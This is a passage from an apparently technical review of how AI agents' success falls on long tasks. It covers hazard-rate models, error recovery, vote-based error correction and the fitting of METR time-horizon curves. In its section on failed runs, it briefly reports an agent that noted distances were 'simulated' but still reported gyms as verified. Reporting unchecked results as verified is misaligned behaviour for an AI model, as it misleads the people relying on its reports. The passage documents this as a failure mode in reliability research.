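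That explanation does not work, because p^n already assumes that agents never repair an error. A lack of recovery would make p^n accurate, not too optimistic. Albayaydh and colleagues' claim is also about runs that stay free of errors, which excludes any run that made an error and later repaired it.

Much of their evidence also fits a constant hazard rate. They cite METR's finding that agents nearly always succeed on tasks that take people less than four minutes, but less than 10% of the time on tasks that take more than four hours. An agent with a constant hazard rate and a 50% success rate at one hour would succeed 95% of the time at four minutes and 6% at four hours. They also cite a travel-planning benchmark on which GPT-4 produced a valid plan 0.6% of the time but met most single constraints far more often. Ten independent constraints, each met 60% of the time, would also all be met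 0.6% of the time.

Better support comes from a study they cite in which web agents' success fell from 40–50% to below 10% when the same tasks followed a longer history of interaction. This suggests that a long history can raise the error rate, though it does not show how the rate changes over a single run. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that average step accuracy fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third, and treats this as a rising hazard rate. But the average includes steps taken after an error, so it can fall even when the hazard rate does not rise. In the earlier contamination example, marginal step success falls from 95% to 78% over ten steps while the hazard rate stays at 5%. Serval's record-keeping experiment is better evidence of a rising rate because it counted only runs with no earlier recognition error, although its design caused part of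 the rise.

Results from tasks of different lengths suggest that failure compounds more slowly than a constant rate predicts. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord withdrew the earlier suggestion of a constant failure rate and concluded that the rate falls. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that such data cannot show whether the rate falls within a task, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces a falling overall rate even if the rate within each task is constant. Failure may compound faster than a constant rate predicts for particular agents on particular tasks, but the evidence in the review does not establish this as a general rule.

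### Which way each estimate errs

The table shows how each kind of dependence affects a forecast made by multiplying step success rates. It assumes that the agent must get every step right and that an error caught by a check is final. Conditional rates from complete runs are correct in every row, but they are hard to measure when few runs reach the later steps.

| Source of dependence | Marginal rates from complete runs | Conditional rates from complete runs | Rates from clean prepared states |
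|---|---|---|---|
| Some tasks are harder, and the evaluator averages each step's rate over tasks | Too low | Correct | Too low |
| An early choice makes the rest of a run easier or harder | Too low | Correct | Too high or too low, depending on the choice built into the state |
| An error that the check catches makes later steps harder | Too low | Correct | Correct |
| A flaw that the check misses makes later steps harder | Usually too low | Correct | Too high |
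| Success on one step uses up budget needed for later steps | Too high | Correct | Too high if each test starts with a fresh budget |

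## When agents repair their mistakes

Because p^n counts every mistake as final, it underestimates the chance of success for an agent that can repair some of its mistakes. To forecast whether such an agent will complete a task, an evaluator needs to know how often the agent makes mistakes and what happens after them.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* offers a simple model with three states. A run is clean if it contains no error, contaminated if it contains an error that the agent could still repair, and failed if the damage is irreversible. At each step, the run moves between states with these probabilities:

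| From | To clean | To contaminated | To failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 − q | q | 0 |
| Contaminated | r | 1 − r − b | b |
| Failed | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Here q is the error rate, r is the recovery rate, and b is the rate at which an unrepaired error becomes fatal. The model is a Markov chain, which means the next state depends only on the current one.

Suppose q is 0.03, b is 0.05 and r is 0.3. A run starts clean, and after one step it is clean with probability 0.97 and contaminated with probability 0.03. After two steps, the probabilities are:

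- clean: 0.97 × 0.97 + 0.03 × 0.30 = 0.9499
- contaminated: 0.97 × 0.03 + 0.03 × 0.65 = 0.0486
- failed: 0.03 × 0.05 = 0.0015

Repeating the calculation up to step 100 (raising the matrix to the 100th power) gives a 62% chance that the run is clean, 5% that it is contaminated and 32% that it has failed. The chance of making no error at all is 0.97^100, or 4.8%. So about 92% of the runs that end clean contain at least one repaired error, and a forecast based on p^n would count all of them as failures.

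The table shows how the result changes with r.

| Recovery rate r | Errors repaired, given enough time | Clean after 100 steps | Contaminated | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 5% | 6% | 89% |
| 0.05 | 50% | 23% | 8% | 69% |
| 0.1 | 67% | 36% | 8% | 56% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 53% | 6% | 41% |
| 0.3 | 86% | 62% | 5% | 32% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 73% | 4% | 23% |

Even a little recovery makes an agent much more likely to end clean. Raising r from 0 to 0.1 lifts that chance from 5% to 36%, whereas halving the error rate of an agent that never recovers would lift it only to 22%. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* concludes that long-run survival in this model depends mainly on r, but this is less true once r is fairly high. Starting from r = 0.3, doubling r, halving q or halving b would each raise the chance of ending clean to between 74% and 78%.

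On each step, a clean run's chance of making a mistake that leads to failure is roughly q × b/(r + b), the chance of a mistake multiplied by the chance that it becomes fatal before the agent repairs it. The three rates therefore matter about equally. With r = 0.3, the result is about 0.4%, so an agent that makes a mistake on 3% of its clean steps fails about as often as one that makes a mistake on about 0.4% of its steps and never repairs any. Its chance of being clean falls below one half after 156 steps, compared with 23 steps without recovery.

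These rates are illustrative, not measured. The model also does not specify whether a run that ends contaminated counts as a success, which depends on whether the final check catches the error.

### Detection, repair and budget

The recovery rate depends on how often the agent notices an error and how often its repairs work. If an agent notices an error with probability 0.5 at each step and its repairs work with probability 0.6, its recovery rate is 0.3. Evaluators should measure the two probabilities separately, because a better repair tool doesn't help an agent that never notices its errors.

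Whether an agent notices an error depends heavily on how visible the error is. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an experiment in which researchers deliberately made agents' tools malfunction. Agents flagged the problem in 91% of trials when the tool returned an explicit error, but in only 59% when it returned a plausible wrong value. In the table-processing tasks described earlier, the software rejected wrong actions immediately, so the model didn't have to find them itself.

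An attempted repair can also make things worse. Another experiment cited in the same paper tested agents that had sent a request to an outside service but lost the confirmation. Simply sending the request again duplicated its effect in 53% of trials, which for a payment would mean paying twice.

Even a successful repair uses up steps. The 62% in the worked case is the chance that a run is clean after 100 steps, and some of those steps went on errors and repairs instead of progress. Suppose the task needs 100 correct steps, and the agent has to redo each step it got wrong once it has repaired the damage. With the same rates as before, a repaired error costs about four steps on average. The chance of completing the task then depends on the budget:

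| Step budget | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|
| 100 | 5% |
| 110 | 38% |
| 120 | 58% |
| No limit | 64% |

With no spare steps, a single mistake makes the agent fail, and p^n is correct again. An evaluator who sets the step budget by counting the steps in a reference solution would therefore fail to measure most of the agent's ability to recover.

### How often agents recover

The most direct measurements come from *When to Intervene?*, which examined 1,259 runs of agents doing web and desktop tasks. Two language models marked the errors, and three researchers checked every annotation. An error counted as repaired only if the record showed the agent had removed it or found a valid way around it. Agents repaired 725 of 1,403 errors, or 52%, without outside help.

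| Model | Tasks | Errors per run | Errors repaired | Unrepaired errors per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Desktop and browser | 1.9 | 46% | 1.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Desktop and browser | 1.0 | 66% | 0.35 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Desktop and browser | 0.8 | 61% | 0.31 |
| GPT-5 | Web | 0.7 | 33% | 0.49 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 made about half as many errors per run as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and repaired a larger share of them, so it left a third as many unrepaired. A forecaster who tracked only the error rate would have missed part of that improvement. GPT-5's figures are not comparable with the others because it did different tasks and its run records had no screenshots. All four models are now well behind the best available.

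Agents repaired a measured 55% of their errors across the desktop and browser tasks, much less than the 86% they eventually repair in the worked case. With a 55% repair rate in the model, and the same error rate and average time before an error is repaired or becomes fatal, the chance of having no unrepaired errors after 100 steps would fall from 62% to 26%.

The median repair took two steps on desktop and browser tasks and three on web tasks. Agents that visibly recognised an error usually did so about one step after making it. But the slowest repair took 78 steps, so some errors must be much harder to repair than others. If every error had the same chance of repair at each step, a median of two steps would mean that hardly any of the 600 timed desktop and browser repairs took more than 25.

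The researchers could also partly predict which errors an agent would repair. Their method used only the task and up to five steps ending with the error. It was right 74–77% of the time, depending on the agent, compared with 56–67% for always guessing the more common outcome. An average recovery rate therefore leaves out differences between errors, just as an average step success rate leaves out differences between tasks.

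Repairing errors was only loosely associated with completing tasks. Among the 727 runs that contained errors, agents completed the task in 60.0% of those where they repaired every error, 18.0% where they repaired some and 20.6% where they repaired none. Runs with only some errors repaired must have had at least two errors, so they were probably harder to begin with, which may explain why agents completed no more of them than of runs with no repairs. Difficulty could also explain part of the high completion rate where agents repaired every error, since easy tasks may make errors easier to repair and the task easier to complete.

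A count of repaired errors can't replace an end-to-end success rate. About a fifth of the runs with no repairs still succeeded, so some unrepaired errors didn't prevent success. Agents also failed 40% of the runs in which they repaired every marked error, perhaps because they ran out of time or could not do the rest of the task.

### Evidence from failed runs

Agents look far worse at recovery in the main study in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, which traced the causes of 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. The error that led to the failure entered at a median of 18% of the way through the run. In 68 runs (72%), something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed. No agent mentioned this evidence in 41 of those runs, and in another 19 an agent acknowledged it but carried on. One agent, checking a list of gyms, noted that the distances were "simulated" but still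 reported the gyms as verified.

Agents acted on the evidence in only seven runs. In 34 runs they responded to some sign of trouble, usually by retrying or making a new plan, but only four responses removed part of the error and none removed all of it. The new plan typically changed the next action but kept the false belief that had caused the agent to loop, so the loop returned in a different form.

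These results are little help in estimating how often agents recover, because a sample of failed runs leaves out every run that succeeded because an agent repaired its mistakes. For each failed run, the annotator also recorded only the earliest error whose consequences reached the final failure, which excluded any error the agent had fully removed. In the three-state model with r = 0.3, agents eventually repair 86% of their errors, but a study of the errors that caused their failures would find no repairs.

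Agents repaired some mistakes even in the runs that failed. People had already marked the decisive mistake in 88 of these runs. In 11 of the 88, the annotator placed the origin of the failure later than the marked mistake, and in most of those 11 the agents had repaired the marked mistake before a different one caused the failure.

Some runs also ended before the agents had a full chance to recover. In the source collection, 26 of 58 runs by one system stopped when the model provider's content filter blocked a request. In 25 of those 26, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The annotations also warrant some caution, because Claude produced them and no person systematically checked them.

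The study gives better evidence on how errors persist. Restoring the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the error came from the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, so a restored agent would probably have repeated it. Saving checkpoints would therefore raise the recovery rate for only some errors. To measure that rate, an evaluator needs to track errors in both successful and failed runs, or insert errors deliberately and count how many the agent repairs.

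### Fitting a chain to agent logs

Marking every error by hand is slow. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (Tran-Truong and Le, 2026) presents TraceToChain, a method that estimates a Markov chain from ordinary logs without needing labels for which steps were wrong. It groups steps by visible features, such as the tool used, any error code and whether the step is a retry. The groups become states such as planning, calling a tool or retrying. The method then counts how often each state leads to every other state, to success and to failure.

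Let Q be the matrix of probabilities of moving between unfinished states, and R the list of probabilities of succeeding on the next step from each state. The chance of success within d steps is the entry for the starting state in

(I + Q + Q² + … + Q^(d−1)) × R

where I is the identity matrix. Each term gives the chance of succeeding on one particular step. An agent can go from planning to a failed tool call, retry and return to planning, so the calculation doesn't treat a mistake as final. An evaluator can also use it to estimate success with a larger step budget without running the agent again.

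Tran-Truong and Le accept a chain only if it passes two tests. The first compares the number of steps that successful runs took with the number the chain predicts. The second checks whether remembering the last two states would improve the chain's fit to the logs enough to justify the added complexity. Both tests are needed because the first can miss this kind of memory. When the researchers generated 15 sets of logs from a process with a two-state memory, the chain passed the first test every time but correctly failed the second.

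They then generated 400 runs for each of seven artificial agents, fitted a chain to half of each set and compared its predictions with the other half. The predicted chance of success by a given step was never more than 5.3 percentage points from the observed rate. But a Markov chain had generated these runs, so the result shows only that the method can recover a Markov chain when there is one. The researchers have yet to test the method on step-by-step logs from real agents.

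A chain built from visible features may not fit real agents, because contamination is often invisible. An agent planning with the wrong file can look the same in the logs as one planning with the right file, even though their chances of success are very different.

The method is also unsuitable for estimating a low success rate from logs that contain no successes. The program adds one to every count to avoid probabilities of zero. Suppose an agent fails all of 100 runs, 20 from each of five states. The program treats each state as having led to one success and 21 failures, so its estimated success rate of 1 in 22, or 4.5%, comes entirely from the added counts.

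### Voting before accepting a step

A system can also catch errors before they affect anything. MAKER, which Meyerson and colleagues used to solve the million-move Towers of Hanoi puzzle, does this by voting on each move. In the three-state model, requiring a lead of k votes reduces q almost to zero, while r stays at zero because nothing later reverses an accepted move.

The voting formula given earlier is easier to understand as odds. Suppose each vote is correct with probability p, and all wrong votes go to the same answer. For every sequence of votes that ends with the correct answer k ahead, a mirror-image sequence ends with the wrong answer k ahead. The two contain the same votes apart from k that change sides, so the odds that the system accepts the correct answer are

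(p / (1 − p))^k to 1

Meyerson and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without built-in reasoning. Its error rate was on the order of 1 in 1,000 moves for responses of normal length. At exactly that rate, the chance of getting a million moves right without voting is effectively zero. Requiring a lead of two votes raises the odds of a correct move to about a million to one, which gives a 35% chance of finishing the puzzle. A lead of three, which MAKER used, raises the odds to about a billion to one and the chance of finishing to 99.9%.

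The system also discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. About 10% of answers longer than roughly 700 tokens were wrong, often because the model's reasoning had become confused and repetitive. Discarding these answers had little effect on the average error rate, because they were rare, but it reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

### When voting works

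Each MAKER prompt contained the full strategy for solving the puzzle, so the system didn't have to work it out. The strategy is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise every other turn and make the only other legal move in between. Every step therefore had a single correct answer that depended only on the current position and the previous move. As a result, the researchers could measure the error rate on a random sample of steps before the full run, and the program could count votes by looking for identical answers.

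Most agent tasks don't come with such a list of steps. Two programmers can fix the same bug with different code, so votes for correct answers may not match. Responses also agree less often when the steps are larger. If each move is correct 99% of the time, voting on whole sequences of 1,000 moves would cost about 23,000 times as much as voting on each move. In a preliminary experiment, Meyerson and colleagues had agents split multiplication problems into parts and vote on both the splits and the answers. With enough votes, the agents solved all the problems with five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six-digit numbers. But a multiplication problem has only one right answer, which makes voting easier than on open-ended work.

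Voting also requires that the model not keep making the same error on the same move. When the researchers ran the model twice on the same 10,000 moves, it got no move wrong both times. But at an error rate of 1 in 1,000, each run would contain only about ten errors, so this check could easily miss a few moves on which the model is usually wrong. The full puzzle contained at least one unusually hard move, which took 18 votes to settle. Two of the wrong answers to it came from the same mistake, reading the bottom disk on a peg as the top one. The model described the resulting position differently in each, so the wrong votes were split between two answers.

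*LEAD* (2026) shows what happens when such moves are more common. In Towers of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, the error rate of OpenAI's o4-mini never exceeded 8% on any step. In Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two sets of pieces swap sides along a row, most steps were almost free of errors, but on larger boards o4-mini and GPT-5.2 got a few steps wrong more than half the time. The models tended to repeat the same mistake, so more votes did not help.

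An average error rate can hide a step on which voting makes the agent less likely to succeed. Suppose a task has 100 steps with an average error rate of 1%, and an answer must lead by three votes to be accepted. If all steps are alike, voting raises the chance of completing the task from 37% to 99.99%. But if one step has an error rate of 60% and the others about 0.4%, voting lowers the chance from 27% to 23%, because the wrong answer usually wins the vote on the hard step. An evaluator therefore has to look for the worst steps as well as sample steps at random.

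The hard steps in Checkers Jumping differed between models, so a vote among several models might succeed where repeated votes by one model fail.

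## Inferring failure rates from success on longer tasks

Step tests forecast success on a whole task from results on short pieces of it. An evaluator can also run an agent on complete tasks of many lengths and infer its failure rate from how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This avoids the need for milestones, prepared states and expert help, since every result comes from a complete run. But each task has only one length, so the evaluator has to compare short tasks with different, longer ones. Most of the disagreement over these estimates comes from that comparison.

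### From task lengths to a time horizon

METR's original collection had 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as recognising which of four files is a shell script. The longest take up to 30 hours. To measure these lengths, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* used more than 800 timed attempts by skilled professionals, who worked for 2,529 hours in total. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. Agents then attempted each task about eight times, and METR marked each run as a success or a failure. For each agent, METR fits the curve

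P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the task's length and h and β are numbers chosen to match the agent's results. When t equals h, the formula gives one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The exponent β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This curve is called log-logistic, because it has the S shape of a logistic curve when length is on a logarithmic scale. Setting the formula equal to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, h × 4^(−1/β). Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, about a quarter as long, which corresponds to a β of about 1.

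Horizons have since grown from minutes to many hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the agent could already do most of the tasks, so few were hard enough to show its limits. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's next round of measurements in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer than the old ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding.

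The human times are uncertain too, particularly for long tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged the collection to 228 tasks in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. The times also depend on who does the work. On a small set of METR's own programming issues, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers, and the agents' success rates matched the rates predicted from the contractors' times.

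### A constant chance of failure

METR's curve describes how success falls with length but does not explain why. Ord's 2025 hypothesis of a constant failure rate offers a reason. If an agent's chance of failing in each minute of human working time is λ, it gets through t minutes with probability (1 − λ)^t. Writing T50 for the length at which this reaches one half gives

S(t) = 2^(−t/T50)

where S(t) is the success rate on tasks of length t. T50 is then a half-life, like that of a radioactive element. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a half-life of 59 minutes means a failure rate of about 1.2% per minute.

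Under this model, doubling a task's length squares the success rate, because 2^(−2t/T50) is the square of 2^(−t/T50). An agent that completes 70% of one-hour tasks would complete 49% of two-hour tasks. The predicted success rate also stays the same however an evaluator divides the task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have a 49% chance on a 60-minute task, and an evaluator would get the same figure by multiplying its chances on six 10-minute parts, or on one 20-minute part and forty 1-minute parts. If the model is right, an evaluator can calculate the success rate on a step of any length from the success rate on long tasks.

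The horizon for any success level p is T50 × ln(p)/ln(0.5), the same relationship as in the horizon-length formula for steps. Ord combined this with METR's finding that horizons double about every seven months to estimate how long it takes before agents can reliably complete tasks that earlier agents completed half the time.

| Success level | Horizon as a share of T50 | Delay after T50 reaches the same length |
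|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.32 | 11 months |
| 90% | 1/6.6 | 1.6 years |
| 99% | 1/69 | 3.6 years |
| 99.9% | 1/693 | 5.5 years |

Ord drew the constant-rate curve over METR's results for six agents and judged that it fit about as well as METR's own curve, although it has one adjustable number instead of two. The 80% horizons fit less well. A constant rate predicts that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon would be 0.32 of its 50% horizon, or 19 minutes, but METR measured 0.25, or 15 minutes. Ord considered this close enough, given how noisy the results were. But METR found that 80% horizons were generally four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, while a constant rate predicts they would be about three times shorter.

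Human results departed further from a constant failure rate. People succeeded on about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, so a constant rate predicts about 6% success at 12 hours, but people still succeeded on more than 20% of tasks that long. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting early mistakes, or that the curve might combine results from people of different ability.

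In the three-state recovery model, even an agent that repairs most of its errors fails at a nearly constant rate once a run is under way. Ord's further inference from the constant rate, that agents were poor at recovering from mistakes, therefore doesn't necessarily follow.

### Curves with a falling failure rate

In February 2026, Ord withdrew the constant-rate hypothesis after another researcher fitted Weibull curves to METR's data. Engineers use these curves to describe machines whose failure rate changes with age. The formula adds one number, the shape k:

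S(t) = 2^(−(t/T50)^k)

The hazard rate is constant when k = 1, as before, rises as the task goes on when k is above 1, and falls when k is below 1. The fitted k was below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones. For people it was about 0.37. The hazard rate falls by about 24% each time the length doubles at k = 0.6, and by about 35% at k = 0.37.

A more flexible curve will always fit at least a little better, but Ord found it convincing that every model's shape parameter was below 1. A shape parameter below 1 means that agents do better than a constant failure rate predicts on tasks longer than their 50% horizon, and worse on shorter ones.

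METR's log-logistic curve fitted the data slightly better than the Weibull curve. The table compares both with a constant failure rate. The Weibull curve has a shape parameter of 0.6. The log-logistic curve has the same 50% horizon, and its β of 0.83 gives it the same slope there.

| Task length, relative to the 50% horizon | Constant rate | Weibull | Log-logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hundredth | 99.3% | 95.7% | 97.9% |
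| One tenth | 93% | 84% | 87% |
| One quarter | 84% | 74% | 76% |
| Equal | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Twice | 25% | 35% | 36% |
| Four times | 6% | 20% | 24% |
| Ten times | 0.1% | 6% | 13% |

The Weibull and log-logistic curves stay within about two percentage points of each other for tasks between a quarter of the 50% horizon and twice its length, so it is hard to tell from METR's data which one fits better. They differ much more at the extremes. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, the 99% horizon would be about ten minutes with a constant failure rate, three minutes on the log-logistic curve and 37 seconds on the Weibull curve. The gap was even larger for the curves fitted to METR's data, where, according to Ord, the Weibull 99% horizon was only a twentieth as long as the log-logistic one. If horizons double every seven months, a factor of twenty is about two and a half years of progress.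 Ord slightly preferred the Weibull curve as more plausible before considering the data, but concluded that horizons at 99% reliability are very uncertain.

METR does not report a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, and they would have to be very short, which makes human completion times hard to measure reliably. A few broken tasks could also change the result, because an agent with a 99% success rate should fail only 1% of the time.

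The shape also matters when converting between success rates on steps and on whole tasks. With a constant failure rate, an agent with a 12-hour horizon completes 99% of ten-minute tasks, and 0.99 raised to the 72nd power is roughly 50%. On the Weibull curve, the same agent completes 95% of ten-minute tasks. Multiplying that rate over 72 steps would predict about 2% success on a 12-hour task, when the true rate is 50%.

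### Tasks with different failure rates

The falling failure rate may come entirely from averaging over easy and hard tasks, as Ord noted in 2025. For example, an agent might have a half-life of one hour on half of the tasks in a collection and eight hours on the other half, with a constant failure rate within each task.

| Task length | Harder tasks | Easier tasks | All tasks | If a constant rate held for the average |
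|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% | 92% | 71% | |
| 2 hours | 25% | 84% | 55% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 71% | 38% | 30% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 50% | 25% | 15% |
| 16 hours | almost 0 | 25% | 13% | 6% |

The last column squares the average from the row above. The actual average is higher each time because the successes on longer tasks come almost entirely from the easier kind of task. An analyst who read the average as a survival curve would wrongly conclude that the agent has a 29% chance of failing in the first hour of a task but, if it reaches the ninth hour, only about a 9% chance of failing in that hour.

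Ruiqi Zhao's *Within-task hazards of AI agents* proves that any log-logistic curve with β of at most 1, and any Weibull curve with a shape of at most 1, could come from a mixture of tasks that each have a constant failure rate. In one simulation, Zhao gave each task a constant rate that differed between tasks. A Weibull curve fitted to the results had a shape of 0.53, lower than the values that had persuaded Ord.

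In Zhao's model, the failure rate within each task follows its own Weibull shape, k, and some tasks are harder than others throughout. A measured Weibull shape of 0.6 means only that k is at least 0.6, because differences between tasks can lower the measured shape but not raise it. The failure rate within a task could therefore be falling, constant or rising. More data of the same kind would not settle which, because all three can produce exactly the same curve.

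### Evidence from repeated runs

METR runs each agent on the same task several times. How often those runs agree can indicate whether tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, which the average curve doesn't show. In the two-kinds example, the agent completes 55% of two-hour tasks. If two runs of the same task are independent, both succeed 6% of the time on the harder tasks and 71% of the time on the easier ones, which averages 38%. If every two-hour task were equally hard, both runs would succeed 55% × 55% = 30% of the time, although the single-run curve would be the same.

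The single-run success rate on four-hour tasks is also 38%. When the failure rate within a task is constant, an agent is as likely to complete the task in both of two runs as it is to complete a task of double the length in one run. If the failure rate rises during a task, one long task is harder than two short ones, so the single-run success rate drops to the double-success rate before the length has doubled. If the failure rate falls, the single-run success rate reaches that level only after the length has more than doubled.

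Zhao turns this into a measurement. Suppose a task's success probability is exp(−Z × (t/s)^k), where Z is larger for harder tasks and s is a constant. The chance that two runs both succeed is the square of this, which doubles the exponent. Lengthening the task by a factor of 2^(1/k) would double the exponent too. So if the mix of hard and easy tasks is the same at every length,

double success at length t = single success at length 2^(1/k) × t

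On a chart where each step in task length is a doubling, the curve for succeeding in both of two runs is the single-run curve shifted left by 1/k doublings. A shift of one doubling means the failure rate is constant, a smaller shift means it rises, and a larger one means it falls. For example, an agent might complete half of one-hour tasks in a single run and 38% of them in both of two runs. If its single-run success rate falls to 38% at an hour and a half, the shift is log2(1.5), or 0.58, and k is about 1.7.

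Zhao applied this to the run records from METR's original collection and from the enlarged one. Across the many versions of the analysis, no model had a 95% interval for the shift that lay entirely above one doubling, so repeated runs give no evidence that failure rates fall within tasks. For the strongest models (50% horizons of at least 100 minutes), many intervals lay entirely below one doubling, which indicates a rising rate. The table gives the counts.

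| Data used | Original collection | Enlarged collection |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks and all pairs of runs | 5 of 5 models | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs of runs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only tasks of up to four hours | 3 of 5 | 8 of 9 |
| Only tasks with measured human times | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
| Only tasks with estimated human times | not possible | 0 of 6 |

The result from the enlarged collection is clear only when tasks with measured and estimated human times are analysed together. Across all models, the median shift was 0.66 for the combined tasks, 0.78 for those with measured times and 0.98 for those with estimated times. A shift of 0.98 corresponds almost exactly to a constant failure rate. Zhao could not identify the reason for these differences. Mixing two groups of tasks with different difficulty can distort the shift, and so can errors in the human times.

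The results also depend on assumptions that METR's data cannot verify. One is that runs of the same task are independent once the task's difficulty is accounted for. If a server problem made several runs fail together, the runs would agree more often and the failure rate would seem to rise. Comparing only runs from different batches removes some of this risk. Zhao's direct test for such correlation was weak, since it would have detected a true correlation of 0.1 in at most 13% of simulations. However, it would take a correlation of at least 0.26 to overturn the result for a strong model. Another assumption is that the mix of difficulty stays the same as tasks get longer, which seems doubtful because the collection uses different sets of tasks for work that takes seconds and work that takes hours. The shift could also be biased if METR reran hard, long tasks more often than others.

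Even if the shift is truly below one, the chance of failing may rise as an agent works, perhaps because errors accumulate, or the time a task takes humans may be a loose measure of how hard it is for an agent. At the extreme, an agent that always completes half of the one-hour tasks and never completes the others has the same rate of single and double success, so the shift is zero. Under the formula, this would imply a failure rate that rises infinitely steeply, but a more natural explanation is that the agent has the skills for only some of the tasks.

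METR's runs are close to that extreme. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, grouped the runs by agent and task and found that in 83% of groups, all runs had the same outcome. If success depended only on the agent and the task's length, and runs were otherwise independent, the figure would have been about 60%. The excess shows that tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty for the same agent, or that runs are correlated for some other reason, but it doesn't show whether failure rates change within a task.

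Nguyen and Fithian also did not assume a linear relationship between human time and difficulty. They found that tasks hardly get harder for agents between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Their curves predicted results on new groups of tasks better than METR's did. The more plausible explanation for the flat stretch is that METR's 30-minute tasks happen to be about as hard for agents as its 2-minute tasks. Reading it as part of a survival curve would imply that agents almost never fail between the second minute of a task and the thirtieth.

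### Forecasts that survive the dispute

Forecasts of average success near the 50% horizon hardly depend on whether the average curve falls because of differences between tasks or changes within them. If an evaluator draws a new task at random from a similar collection, the curve gives the right probability in either case. The choice of formula also matters little in that range. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fitted both a constant-rate curve and METR's curve to results on maths problems that solvers answer by writing programs. The two curves ranked the models similarly and gave horizons of the same order of magnitude.

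The estimated growth of horizons over time is also fairly reliable. METR found almost the same doubling time for the 80% horizon, 204 days, as for the 50% horizon, as one would expect if newer models' success curves shifted toward longer tasks without changing shape. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis with various allowances for uncertainty in the human completion times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons themselves were less certain. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and an error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3. Such an error shifts every model's horizon in the same direction, so it has little effect on the trend. The trend could still be wrong if METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, but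 ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test this.

Forecasts of very high success rates are unreliable because they depend on the part of the curve where the formulas disagree by a factor of twenty. Forecasts for tasks much longer than any in the collection are also unreliable. At ten times the 50% horizon, the three formulas in the earlier comparison give success rates of 0.1%, 6% and 13%. Nguyen and Fithian add that there is no reason to expect longer tasks, once they are built, to follow the same relationship between human time and difficulty.

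The average curve also predicts success on a particular task poorly. Zhao's estimates for GPT-5 in the original collection imply that, at its 50% horizon of about two hours, the agent would complete roughly 45% of tasks in both of two runs. If it completed a task once, it would therefore have about a 90% chance of completing it again. For a single two-hour task, an evaluator would learn more from running it a few times than from the curve. Zhao cites another reanalysis in which the 80% horizon changed by about a factor of ten depending on whether it described a typical task or the average over all tasks.

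The dispute matters most when an evaluator wants to predict how an agent would do on a longer version of a particular task. An agent that completes a two-hour task 80% of the time would complete a four-hour version 64% of the time if its failure rate is constant, 71% if the rate falls as the task goes on (with a shape parameter of 0.6), and 48% if it rises (with a shape parameter of 1.7). METR's data are not enough to tell which is right, because METR never ran the same task at two lengths.

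### Running one task at several lengths

Zhao proposes dividing a long task into nested versions and running each one repeatedly. For example, an eight-hour project might have checkable results after one, two and four hours. The evaluator would make each of these results the goal of a separate task, with the same starting point and the same instructions up to that result, and run the agent on all four versions, including the full project. Comparing the success rates of two versions, one twice as long as the other, would show whether doubling the length squares the success rate. Because all the versions come from one project, differences between projects cannot cause the result.

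This comparison would take many runs. With 100 runs each of a two-hour and a four-hour version, the difference between the measured four-hour success rate and the square of the two-hour success rate has a standard error of about eight percentage points. That gives a reasonable chance of distinguishing a constant failure rate from the rising one in the example, where the gap is 16 points. Distinguishing a constant failure rate from the falling one, where the gap is 7 points, would take about 500 runs of each version. An evaluator could spread the runs over several projects, as long as they compare each project's versions only with one another.

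Runs of the same task can still differ, for example in an early choice, and these differences alone can make an agent seem less likely to fail as the task goes on. Zhao therefore suggests also inserting errors deliberately, to separate their effects from those of the agent's own mistakes and recovery. An agent may also put less work into the first two hours of an eight-hour project than into a two-hour project, just as agents put less work into one stage of the fruit fly analysis when it was part of the full analysis.

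The experiments by Sinha and colleagues and by Serval already follow models through one kind of task. But adding numbers and keeping records repeat the same simple operation, while the later hours of a software project usually require different skills from the first hours.

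## What failed step tests say about many attempts

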